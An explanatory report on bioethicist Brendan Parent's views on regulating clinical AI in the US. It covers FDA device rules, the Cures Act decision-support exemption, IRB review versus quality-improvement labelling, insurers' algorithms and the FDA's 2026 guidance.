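# Brendan Parent on the legal and regulatory oversight of clinical AI

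## Who Brendan Parent is and which US rules applied to clinical AI in 2023

Brendan Parent is an American lawyer and bioethicist who directs medical ethics at NYU Langone Health, an academic medical center in New York. He works mainly on organ transplantation, but a smaller and more recent part of his work concerns the regulation of clinical AI, which is software that uses statistical or machine-learning models to inform or make decisions about patients' care. Examples include a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and one that warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

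No single US statute governed clinical AI in 2023, when Parent made his public remarks about it, but two older bodies of law covered parts of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sale of products for medical use under device law. Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) decide under research law whether investigators may carry out a study on people. Much hospital software fell outside both bodies of law, and most of what Parent has said about AI concerns those gaps.

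### Parent's career and his record on AI

Parent has a law degree from Georgetown. He held a fellowship in medical ethics at NYU Langone and a legal fellowship at the New York Task Force on Life and the Law, which advises the state on bioethics policy. He is now an associate professor of population health and surgery. The research summary on his faculty page, NYU Langone Health's *Brendan Parent*, starts with his work on organ donation and transplantation, which covers who should be eligible for a transplant, how to allocate scarce organs fairly, when surgeons may recover organs after a patient's heart has stopped, and whether to transplant animal organs into people. "Regulation of big data and artificial intelligence in health care settings" appears near the end, as more recent research.

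He also advises transplant programs and acts as an independent advocate for living donors. In September 2026 he joined Martin, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) in publishing *The INTEGRITY guidelines*, which give ethical guidance for research involving deceased donors. He also works more broadly in health law, chairing the New York State Bar Association's committee on ethical issues in health care and editing the association's Health Law Journal, according to NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Members*.

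Brendan Parent's biographies mentioned AI before he was promoted to associate professor. One of them, the National Kidney Foundation's *Transplant Advisory Committee Member*, lists AI in health research among his current interests. He later spoke to a journalist for InformationWeek's *How AI Ethics Are Being Shaped in Health Care Today*. The article is undated but probably comes from the second half of 2023, because its writer treats the safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House that July as recent news. Nemours' *Brendan Parent, JD*, a speaker biography with financial disclosures from June 2025, lists him as principal investigator on nonprofit and government grants that cover AI in health care among other topics. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Brendan Parent* puts the total in the millions of dollars, but that sum also covers transplant research and alternatives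 to animal experiments. Neither biography gives a title or a funder for the AI work, so the amount spent on it is unclear.

Parent's known statements on clinical AI, in his own words, are a handful of quotations in one InformationWeek article. He told the magazine that insurers' algorithms need oversight, that AI will inevitably harm some patients, that a bad accident could set the field back, that the process for medical software was not codified enough, and that some developers avoid research review by calling their tests quality improvement. He did not propose a statute there, or a rule for who should pay when an AI tool injures someone. That may partly reflect how he sees his job. In an interview about his transplant work with the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, he described bioethics as finding the right questions and then "letting the stakeholders come to their own decisions."

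Some of Parent's colleagues work on AI more directly than he does, and their conclusions are their own. Zachary Griffen, a postdoctoral fellow in Parent's section, is studying how quality improvement grew from a factory management technique into a category for governing medical AI, as he explains in the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Zachary Griffen*. Kellie Owens, a sociologist in the section, studies the social and technical infrastructure that machine-learning tools need in hospitals.

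### When software counts as a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intent from labels, advertising, design and the circumstances of sale, so one product can be a device while another that uses the same mathematics is not. A model that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need next week is not a device, but one that uses much the same records to predict which patient will go into septic shock probably is, unless an exemption applies. Regulators call software that serves a medical purpose by itself "software as a medical device", to distinguish it from the code inside a scanner or an infusion pump.

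Products regulated as medical devices face stricter requirements as their risk rises. For many moderate-risk products, the maker must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A novel product of low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness. For example, Eyenuk, which makes the eye-screening program EyeArt, worked with the FDA to design a clinical trial and tested the software on thousands of patients, as InformationWeek reported. The company had obtained several clearances by mid-2023.

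Congress took some software out of this system in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. It excluded programs for billing and scheduling, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and certain systems that store or display patient records. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. This last exemption matters most for clinical AI, and a program has to meet all four of its conditions:

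1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
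4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

EyeArt fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs of the eye. A program that matches a patient's chart against published treatment guidelines, and shows the doctor which guideline it used, could meet all four. The exemption seems to be based on the idea that a doctor who can check the reasoning is a sufficient safeguard, much as with a textbook. None of the four conditions directly concerns the software's accuracy or how badly an error would harm a patient. Congress let the FDA bring exempt decision support back under device law, but the agency must first find that serious harm is reasonably likely and then issue a formal order after public comment.

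In September 2022 the FDA published its final guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and interpreted the conditions narrowly. It read "pattern" in the first condition to include repeated or sequential measurements. Software that analyzes the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor therefore loses the exemption, while a single blood glucose result counts as ordinary medical information. The agency interpreted the second condition as requiring the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss when making a decision, and whose relevance the profession already understands and accepts.

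The third condition caused the most trouble. The FDA interpreted it to mean that exempt software may offer a clinician a list of options, but may not give a specific diagnosis or directive, give a risk score for a particular disease, or support a time-critical decision. The agency worried about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, which it thought more likely when the computer offers a single answer or the clinician has little time. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommended that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it, and how well it performed in validation, and that they point out a patient's missing or unusual data. Makers would not have to explain every weight in a neural network, but a vendor that keeps its method and validation data secret would struggle to meet this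 condition.

FDA guidance is not binding law, and software companies thought the agency had gone too far. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the document, arguing that the agency had added restrictions Congress never wrote. The coalition's objection was reasonable for risk scores, since the statute does not distinguish them from other recommendations. The FDA's position on urgent decisions is easier to defend, though the fourth condition supports it better than the third, because a doctor with two minutes to act cannot do much independent review. The narrow reading was still the FDA's stated policy when Parent spoke, and remained so until the agency revised the guidance in January 2026.

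### When testing software counts as research

Device law mostly covers products and the companies that sell them. The other body of law covers studies, and its-central regulation is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), which many federal departments and agencies share. It defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Because of the word "designed", whether a project counts as research depends on its purpose. If a hospital's only aim is to improve its own care, it is not doing research in the legal sense, even if it collects data very carefully and exposes patients to some risk in doing so. Publishing the results afterward does not by itself turn the project into research.

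The project must also involve human subjects, which the rule defines as living individuals whom an investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or specimens the investigator uses. Analyzing named patients' records can therefore count even if nobody meets the patients. People who have died do not count. Parent is familiar with this exclusion because his transplant work includes the ethics of research on the deceased, where investigators may operate on a body with no duty under the Common Rule to seek IRB review. His complaint about AI is similar in that a legal definition excludes an activity from a system of review that many people would expect to cover it.

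The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. A start-up that pays for its own trial in a private hospital may not be subject to it. In practice, the rule's standards apply more widely, because many hospitals and universities require the same review for all their human research, and Maryland imposes the federal standards by state law. Some companies also choose to seek review. According to InformationWeek, Woebot Health, which makes a mental health chatbot, says all its clinical studies go through an IRB.

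An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before a study starts, the members check that the investigators have minimized risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that participants are selected fairly, and that the plan protects privacy. They also decide what participants must be told before they consent. The board can demand changes to the study, refuse it, or stop it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

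An IRB can waive consent when a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and meets some further conditions. Investigators who want to test an alert across a whole hospital may well ask for a waiver. Some studies of existing records are exempt from full review. An IRB judges whether a particular study treats its participants acceptably, and its approval neither certifies the software nor gives a company permission to sell it.

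### One sepsis alert under both sets of rules

Suppose a hospital buys a program that checks each patient's record every fifteen minutes. It combines age, vital signs, laboratory results and medications into a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and pages a nurse when the score passes 60.

An FDA reviewer would start with the vendor's intended use for the program, which is to detect a disease. That makes it a device unless it meets all four conditions of the Cures Act. It may meet the first if it uses only occasional charted readings, though repeated vital signs could count as a pattern. Ordinary chart data meets the second. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, the program fails the third because it produces a risk score for one disease and calls for a fast response. It probably fails the fourth as well if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The guidance left little doubt that the program is a device,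 because the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician among its examples of devices.

Hospitals had been using such alerts for years without FDA clearance. The best-known came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system and published the results in 2021. At the score threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Discussing a case of this kind, a guest columnist in Clinical Leader (2026) wrote that hospitals have little way to judge a tool before they start using it if the vendor keeps its design and validation data private.

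An IRB office would instead ask why the hospital is turning the alert on and what it plans to do with the results. If the hospital activates the alert on every ward and tracks its own sepsis deaths to adjust the threshold, the office will probably classify the work as quality improvement, and no board will review it. If the hospital activates the alert on a randomly chosen half of its wards to learn whether hospitals in general should use it, the work is research. If that research is federally funded, the Common Rule requires IRB review unless an exemption applies. In both cases, a patient on a ward with the alert runs much the same risk of a missed infection or unnecessary antibiotics.

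The FDA has its own regulations on consent and IRB review, which apply to clinical investigations of devices regardless of who funds them or whether they are designed to produce generalizable knowledge. If the sepsis alert is a device, and the hospital sets out to learn from its patients whether the alert is safe or effective, the project may need IRB review under FDA rules even if the Common Rule does not apply. The hospital will notice this only if someone there has recognized the software as a device.

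## Parent's argument that AI tested as quality improvement escapes research review

Parent argues that hospitals can test a clinical AI tool on patients without research review if they call the work quality improvement. He told InformationWeek that a number of machine-learning applications were "bypassing research regulatory structures" in this way. No IRB then checks whether the hospital is adequately protecting people who are "technically participants in a trial."

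Parent made the point in two sentences and left some of the steps implicit. The full argument is roughly this:

1. A hospital that introduces an AI tool to find out whether it works, and whether it has unintended consequences, is testing it on patients.
2. Those patients face the same kinds of risk as participants in a trial, so they should have the same independent protection.
3. If the hospital calls the test quality improvement, it does not need an IRB's approval.
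4. Some AI tools reach patients in this way.
5. Some patients who are in effect trial participants therefore go without the protection that a trial would give them.

The argument's weak point is the idea that a hospital can choose whether to call a project quality improvement or research. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises that a quality improvement project may also be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to collect scientific evidence of how well it works. Under separate HHS guidance, purely local improvement work is not research. Introducing a new AI tool could fit either description, because most hospitals would want both better care and evidence that the tool works.

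A patient could therefore miss out on review because the hospital mislabeled a study as quality improvement, perhaps to save time, or because it correctly applied a definition that depends on the project's purpose and ignores the risk to patients. Parent's wording suggests mislabeling, but the problem with the definition is better documented.

### The same alert as a study and as quality improvement

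Suppose a hospital buys a deterioration alert, a program that predicts which patients on ordinary wards will soon need intensive care and pages a nurse when the risk is high. The alert could harm patients if staff check on them less often because it hasn't gone off, or if false alarms pull the nurse away from someone sicker.

The hospital first plans a study on half its wards to learn whether alerts like this one save lives. It then drops the study and turns on the alert as quality improvement, to reduce its own emergency transfers.

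| | As a study | As quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan | An IRB, including someone with no other tie to the hospital | Whoever the hospital chooses, such as an internal committee |
| What patients are told | Whatever the IRB requires, which may be nothing if it waives consent | Whatever the hospital decides, which may be nothing |
| Who watches for harm | The investigators, who report unexpected problems to the IRB | Hospital staff, through the usual safety procedures |
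| What is published | Probably the results, since the aim is to inform other hospitals | Possibly nothing, though the hospital is free to publish |

Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues argue in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* (2015) that the conditions for waiving consent are appropriate for virtually all quality improvement and much of the research on it. If consent is waived, a patient on a study ward may know no more about the alert than a patient in the quality improvement project.

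The larger difference is that the FDA's rules for these boards (21 CFR 56; eCFR, *Institutional Review Boards*, 1981) bar investigators from changing an approved study without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard. Investigators would need that agreement to raise the alert's threshold halfway through because nurses were tired of the pages, whereas a manager running a quality improvement project could raise it the same day. If the alert turned out to be useless, the hospital could also switch it off without telling other hospitals that were considering buying it.

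Hospitals do run AI projects without seeking IRB approval. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot of software that drafts clinicians' notes. The pilot's governance team, which included lawyers and senior physicians, did not seek IRB approval because the health system's policy did not require it for purely local improvement projects. An internal committee oversaw consent and privacy instead. This matches the procedure Parent described, but a note-drafting tool is probably less dangerous than a deterioration alert, and the pilot was meant to study workflow and settle a labor union's concerns.

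### The Huntsman Cancer Institute project

A project at the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah is a better test of Parent's claim, because the team sent its plan to an IRB. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates a cancer patient's risk of visiting an emergency department within 60 days. Huntsman wanted to find high-risk patients early and offer them hospital-level care at home. Flatiron Health, a cancer data company, built the model from the health system's records.

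In early 2020 the team tried the model on 1,236 current patients, randomly divided into two groups. For 633 of them, the team compared the model's predictions with what happened over the next 60 days. Only 22% of the patients the model had marked as high risk visited an emergency department, and the model had identified just 32% of all the patients who did. For the other 603, a nurse practitioner also reviewed the records of everyone the model had marked as high risk and judged that 76% would qualify for home care.

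The project had a written protocol, random assignment and a pre-specified analysis, and it later resulted in a journal article. The University of Utah's IRB nevertheless determined that it was quality improvement and did not meet the federal definition of human subjects research, so it needed no IRB oversight.

The team did not bypass the board, but the case supports Parent's broader concern because the board itself concluded that a randomized test of a prediction model on current patients was outside its remit. That conclusion was defensible, since Huntsman wanted to improve its own program and clinicians made every enrollment decision. The risk was also modest, because doctors could still refer patients whom the model had missed. Yet Coombs and colleagues offer their framework to other health systems and call it generalizable, while warning that the model may not work elsewhere. Another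 board could reasonably have called the project research. For example, staff who use NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026) to classify a project have to consider whether it randomizes participants to make differences between groups more convincing.

Fiscella and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty is unavoidable. A large health plan may randomize patients in an improvement project only to get the right answer before a national rollout, so rigorous methods do not distinguish research from quality improvement. They argue that generalizability does not either, because every improvement project applies its findings to future patients, while many trials exclude so many people that their results apply to few. They add that project leaders may describe their intentions in whatever way avoids review. Zachary Griffen, Parent's colleague at NYU Langone, likewise calls the boundary between research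 and quality improvement historically porous in *How Management Made Medicine*.

Parent's claim that "a number of" AI applications reach patients this way is plausible, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have given a count. *The Wild West of Medicine* (2025) notes that there is little research on how individual hospitals deploy and govern AI.

### When the FDA's device rules still apply

Parent's claim is too broad for software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's separate rules for testing devices, *Investigational Device Exemptions* (21 CFR 812; eCFR, 1980), cover clinical investigations to determine whether a device is safe or effective, and they contain no general exception for quality improvement. A hospital that starts such an investigation and runs it with its own employees is legally the sponsor and has a sponsor's duties.

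Those duties depend on the device's risk. If a failure could seriously harm patients, as with many tools important for diagnosis or treatment, the hospital must apply to the FDA and wait for approval. A deterioration alert could well fall into this group. For a lower-risk device, the hospital can skip the application, but it must explain to an IRB why the risk is not significant, get the board's approval, and make sure investigators obtain informed consent under 21 CFR 50. Since January 2024 the FDA has allowed boards to waive consent for some minimal-risk studies.

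For hospitals, the most important exemption from the device-testing rules covers investigations of a device that the FDA has found substantially equivalent to an older one, as long as the hospital uses it according to the labeling the agency reviewed. Another covers certain noninvasive diagnostic devices if clinicians confirm each diagnosis with an established method. A vendor would have a weak case for claiming this second exemption for a deterioration alert on the ground that a nurse examines every patient it flags, because nobody confirms the result when the alert misses a patient.

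Even an exempt study may need IRB review if the vendor plans to use the results in an FDA application. The FDA can refuse to consider data from a study that no IRB approved and oversaw.

The device rules would therefore apply if a hospital set out to learn whether an uncleared deterioration alert worked, even if it called the project quality improvement. They would not apply if the software was not a device, or if the hospital switched the alert on and never investigated the results, although the vendor might be breaking the law by selling the alert. Oddly, the hospital that checks its tool most carefully takes on the most duties.

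The Huntsman model may well have been outside device law. Clinicians could review the basis for its predictions, one of the conditions of the Cures Act exemption, and it predicted emergency visits rather than a particular disease. Parent's description is accurate for tools like that, but the law already requires review for uncleared devices, and some IRB offices remind staff of this. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's guide *Not Human Subjects Research (NHSR)* warns that a project involving a device may need IRB review under the FDA's separate definition of research.

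### Objections to IRB review

The most practical objection is that IRBs are slow. Fiscella and colleagues cite studies in which review times for the same project varied widely between boards. If a deterioration alert works, patients may die while the hospital waits for permission to use it. But this is a better argument for quick review than for no review. A one-week review could probably take place while the hospital installs the software and trains its nurses. The hospital also does not yet know whether the alert works, so the delay might just as easily protect patients from a bad one.

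Many AI tools also carry little risk, and holding a full board meeting about each one would waste time. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues report in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (2025) that reviewers at one large US health system classed about half of the AI tools they examined as low-risk. That figure includes software for back-office work and cybersecurity, so the share among clinical tools is probably lower. Someone still has to decide which tools are safe, and the manager who wants the software should not do it alone. Wells and colleagues also found that many tools lacked the evidence to justify introducing them and needed a pilot or more research first. This supports Parent's premise that a hospital introducing a new tool is often testing it.

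IRB members may not know enough about machine learning to judge a tool. The FDA's rules let a board invite outside experts to help review a study, though the experts cannot vote. At Emory IRB (2026), investigators already submit an AI form with their protocol, reviewers screen the study for AI-specific problems, and an expert advises the board if necessary.

Outside experts cannot solve a related problem. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, worry that this could prevent boards from addressing harm to whole communities, such as algorithmic bias. Margaret Levi, a Stanford political scientist, made a similar point in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* and has proposed a separate review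 of research's effects on society. But Parent's complaint is about the patients on whom AI is tested, and IRBs exist to protect those patients.

Quality improvement can also be a serious form of oversight. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals set up permanent units to monitor their algorithms, because a model's accuracy can decline as patients and clinical practice change. These units would keep monitoring after a study ended, when an IRB would usually stop. However, a unit would still belong to the hospital that chose the software, and it would begin monitoring only once patients were exposed, so a hospital could sensibly have both the unit and IRB review.

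### Proposals for closing the gap

Fiscella and colleagues propose that patients' protection no longer depend on whether a project is classed as research or quality improvement. They think the current system protects patients too little in quality improvement and too much in low-risk research on quality improvement. Under their proposal, a project leader would submit about one page describing the project's usefulness, methods, selection of patients, risks and approach to consent. A trained reviewer would approve the project or refer it to a committee within a week, ideally within a few days. The committee would be independent and include patients, ethicists and experts in quality improvement. A second person would periodically audit the reviewer's decisions.

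The deterioration alert would go through this process under either label, so the hospital would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. The proposal is not specific to AI, and reviewers would also need to ask how the vendor validated the model and who will monitor it.

MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) has those questions. The center, which works on the conduct and ethics of clinical trials, wrote the framework with WCG, a company that runs IRBs. A reviewer works through seven questions:

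1. Is the activity research under the federal definition?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. Is the AI the intervention, or does it only help to run the study?
4. What is known about the algorithm and its intended use?
5. Has anyone analyzed its risks?
6. Is the study exempt under the Common Rule?
7. Does it pose more than minimal risk?

The reviewer's other questions depend on the tool's stage of development. If the tool is already being used on participants, the reviewer asks whether it is a medical device, whether clinicians check its output, and whether it will keep changing as it learns from new data.

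This should improve IRB review of AI research, but it would not close the gap Parent describes. A local quality improvement project usually leaves the review process at the first question, although the MRCT Center warns that it may be research if the hospital plans to apply the lessons more widely. The questions about device status come much later, so a reviewer who followed the order strictly could excuse a test of an uncleared device from review before anyone had considered the FDA's rules.

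FAIR-AI, the framework Wells and colleagues developed for their own health system, applies when the hospital decides to use a tool, so it covers quality improvement but not tools that patients have agreed to in an IRB-approved study. It also excludes simple scoring systems and physical devices with built-in AI. A senior employee, who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical, takes responsibility for the tool and describes its purpose, evidence, expected benefits and worst-case scenarios. A data science team then applies ten screening questions, and any tool that does not pass all of them gets an in-depth review.

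The deterioration alert would need the in-depth review because it supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment. If it appeared to be a device without FDA clearance, the reviewers would class it as high-risk and refer it to the health system's AI governance committee. The committee could approve it, require a pilot or research study, or reject it. If the hospital went ahead, the clinical leader would have to confirm regularly that the alert was still delivering its benefits and had not created unforeseen risks. High-risk tools also need regular staff training and a label explaining the tool to users.

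FAIR-AI would fill much of the gap, and its monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the tool. But its initial reviewers work for the health system that wants the software, so patients do not get the independent protection that Parent thinks they are owed. Of the three proposals, only the one by Fiscella and colleagues would provide that protection in a quality improvement project. A hospital could combine the two by using FAIR-AI to identify risky tools and an independent committee to decide whether to try them on patients. Both are voluntary, however, and a hospital that uses the quality improvement label to avoid review has little reason to adopt either.

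## Device rules, insurers' algorithms and liability since 2023

Parent's most specific remark to InformationWeek was his complaint about quality improvement, but he also commented more broadly on medical software, insurers' algorithms and harm to patients. Federal agencies and states have since changed some of the rules he discussed, and a few of the changes reduce oversight.

### The FDA's 2026 guidance

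Parent said there had been plenty of conversation about how to develop, implement and monitor medical AI, "but it hasn't been codified enough." Two years later, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen made a similar point in *Regulation of Health and Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes health AI as falling between regulators and often outside the laws on medical products, privacy, research and quality of care.

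The main change to the device rules came on January 6, 2026, when the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers the same four conditions of the Cures Act exemption, but the FDA now interprets them more generously.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Repeated measurements could count as a pattern, which made the software a device | Occasional measurements generally do not count as a pattern |
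| A single recommendation | Software that gave one was a device | The FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for one disease | Software that gave one was a device | The FDA will not enforce device rules for some scores |
| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed disclosure of methods and data | Much the same list, but a general summary may be enough |
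| Urgent decisions | Software that supported them was a device | No real change |

The FDA said it would use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation or a risk score, which means that the agency chooses not to regulate the software even though it may not meet the exemption and may still legally be a device. One example is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need FDA review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it relied on genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency gives no cutoff between those time frames. A developer whose model predicts 60 days ahead, as the Huntsman model did, has to guess whether it needs review.

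The sepsis alert would probably still be a device. The charted vital signs it uses are now less likely to count as a pattern, but clinicians need to respond to it quickly, and in the FDA's revised examples, software for urgent situations fails both the third and fourth conditions.

The agency published the guidance without asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Industry seems to have been fairly content. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says the new version significantly relaxes the requirements and drew less backlash than the old one, which Senator Bill Cassidy had criticized in 2024 for departing from the Cures Act. Gonzalez and Newberger think companies with proprietary algorithms will welcome the lighter disclosure requirements, but question whether the FDA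 has put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

The sharpest objection came from Goodman and Morgan (2026), two University of Maryland researchers who warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency kept many existing policies and made no fundamental deregulatory shift. They could both be right, because little has changed for software that reads scans or handles emergencies, while developers of tools for less urgent diagnoses have much more freedom.

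The guidance addresses little of Parent's complaint, which was about how people develop, implement and monitor AI. It mainly sets out which software the FDA will regulate. It is also not binding, and the agency can withdraw its enforcement discretion later.

*Bridging the gap*, a 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet Digital Health by Corso, Kim and colleagues, argues that ambiguous rules and light enforcement lead health systems to keep using some decision support software that they know falls under FDA oversight. Corso and colleagues are most worried about high-risk software that shapes the standard of care. The sepsis alerts that hospitals used for years without clearance fit this description. The viewpoint calls for public disclosure of the decision support software in use, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and clearer guidance. Disclosure would probably help most, because patients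 and researchers currently have no easy way to learn which tools a hospital runs.

A federal rule adopted after Parent spoke requires makers of certified electronic health records to give hospitals information about the AI built into them, such as how developers trained it. A later proposed rule, known as HTI-5, would drop this requirement. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that officials justified the proposal by saying the information had not been shown to be clinically useful. The article counters that purchasing and compliance staff need the information to decide whether to buy a tool, and that it was never mainly for doctors at the bedside. Certified records systems support more than 96% of US hospitals.

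### Insurers' algorithms

Parent told InformationWeek that insurers' algorithms are subject to the same limitations, biases and mistakes as any others, and that they therefore need review "to ensure that they're actually fair." Insurers use such software for prior authorization, in which they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and to check claims afterward. FDA device law generally does not apply because a payment decision is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, although a refusal may well determine whether the patient gets the treatment.

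The article's main legal example was K.W. v. Armstrong, a class action in which the American Civil Liberties Union represented Idaho adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho had used a formula to set their benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Jacqueline Schafer, a former assistant attorney general in two other states, told the magazine that the formula cut benefits by 30% and that Idaho refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs sued for access to the formula and found errors in its assumptions. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

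The case supports Parent's call for review, since nobody outside the state could find the errors until the plaintiffs obtained the formula. But it is of limited use against a private insurer. Due process binds governments, so someone with commercial insurance has to rely on the policy, state insurance law or federal regulation. The case also concerned whether the formula was accurate and open to challenge. "Fair" could equally mean that an algorithm treats different groups of patients alike, and an algorithm could meet either standard without meeting the other.

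Regulators have since written rules for some coverage decisions. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans (private plans the federal government pays to cover mainly older people) have had to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. They may use an algorithm to help, but may not refuse care because of what it predicts for similar patients. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires insurers to apply their AI tools fairly, review them periodically and open them to state inspection.

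A third rule, issued by the civil rights office at HHS in May 2024, bars discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and other traits in "patient care decision support tools", according to MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don't forget about the algorithms*. This is close to what Parent asked for, but the rule concerns tools used in patient care, so it may not cover software that only processes claims.

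Doctors' organizations mostly want a physician to review coverage decisions. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the American Medical Association (AMA) says physicians with suitable expertise should do this. The AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities* lists health plans' use of AI, including when a physician must step in, as one of three subjects for state lawmaking.

A dispute over the insurer Cigna suggests that a physician's signature may not protect patients much. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims without doctors reading them, and a class action alleged that its doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. Cigna told InformationWeek that the reporting was skewed and that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. It also said that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms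 or AI. If PxDx involves no AI, a law limited to AI might not cover it, even though a patient could receive the same unexpected bill. Lawmakers would do better to regulate automated coverage decisions whatever software is used. If the allegations are true, a rule requiring a doctor to approve each denial also needs some check on how long the doctor spends on it.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, president of the AMA in 2023, thought the deeper problem was prior authorization. He told the magazine that companies were already selling doctors software to fight insurers' software, and that it would be better to remove unnecessary authorizations than to have an "arms race". Lisa Martino of SS&C Blue Prism, an automation company, defended such software, saying it can find missing information on a form before anyone submits it, which saves time and reduces denials. That is plausible for paperwork, but checking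 a form is different from judging whether a patient needs the treatment.

### Harm as a reason to regulate early

Asked whether AI would inevitably harm patients, Parent said, "Yes, the question is how much." He thought the field was moving a little too fast. He said that if "a few overzealous pioneers" caused a serious accident, hospitals and regulators might be frightened into stopping development or use altogether.

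Someone who mainly wants more AI in medicine could accept this argument, because it calls for some caution now to avoid a ban later. It depends on the predictions that AI's failures will be visible enough to cause alarm and that early regulation would prevent some of them.

Parent's first prediction has not come true so far. In a 2026 AMA survey cited by JUCM, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, about double the 2023 level, and the FDA has loosened its rules in the meantime. Many failures may never become public. Price (2026) says in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that reports of even obvious injuries do not always reach the FDA. Because some patients get worse anyway, staff have no particular reason to blame the software when a sepsis alert fails to go off. A tool could therefore harm many people without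 causing the scandal Parent feared. This is a reason to doubt his forecast, but it is also a better argument for early monitoring than the one he gave, because no public outcry would force anyone to fix the tool.

The second prediction depends on what the regulator requires. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Companies may have run tests that they never registered or published. Still, FDA clearance is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health, so bringing more software under the same process would not necessarily prevent much harm.

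Medicine is already dangerous without AI. A 2023 study cited by InformationWeek found that 23.6% of patients admitted to US hospitals suffered an adverse event, such as a medication error, a fall or an infection. If a tool could prevent some of these events, delaying its approval also harms patients. Goodman and Morgan worry about the FDA's guidance, but they expect AI to give patients who struggle to see a doctor better advice and easier refills, often at little or no cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but it says that rules could be miscalibrated in either direction, which would include rules that are too lax.

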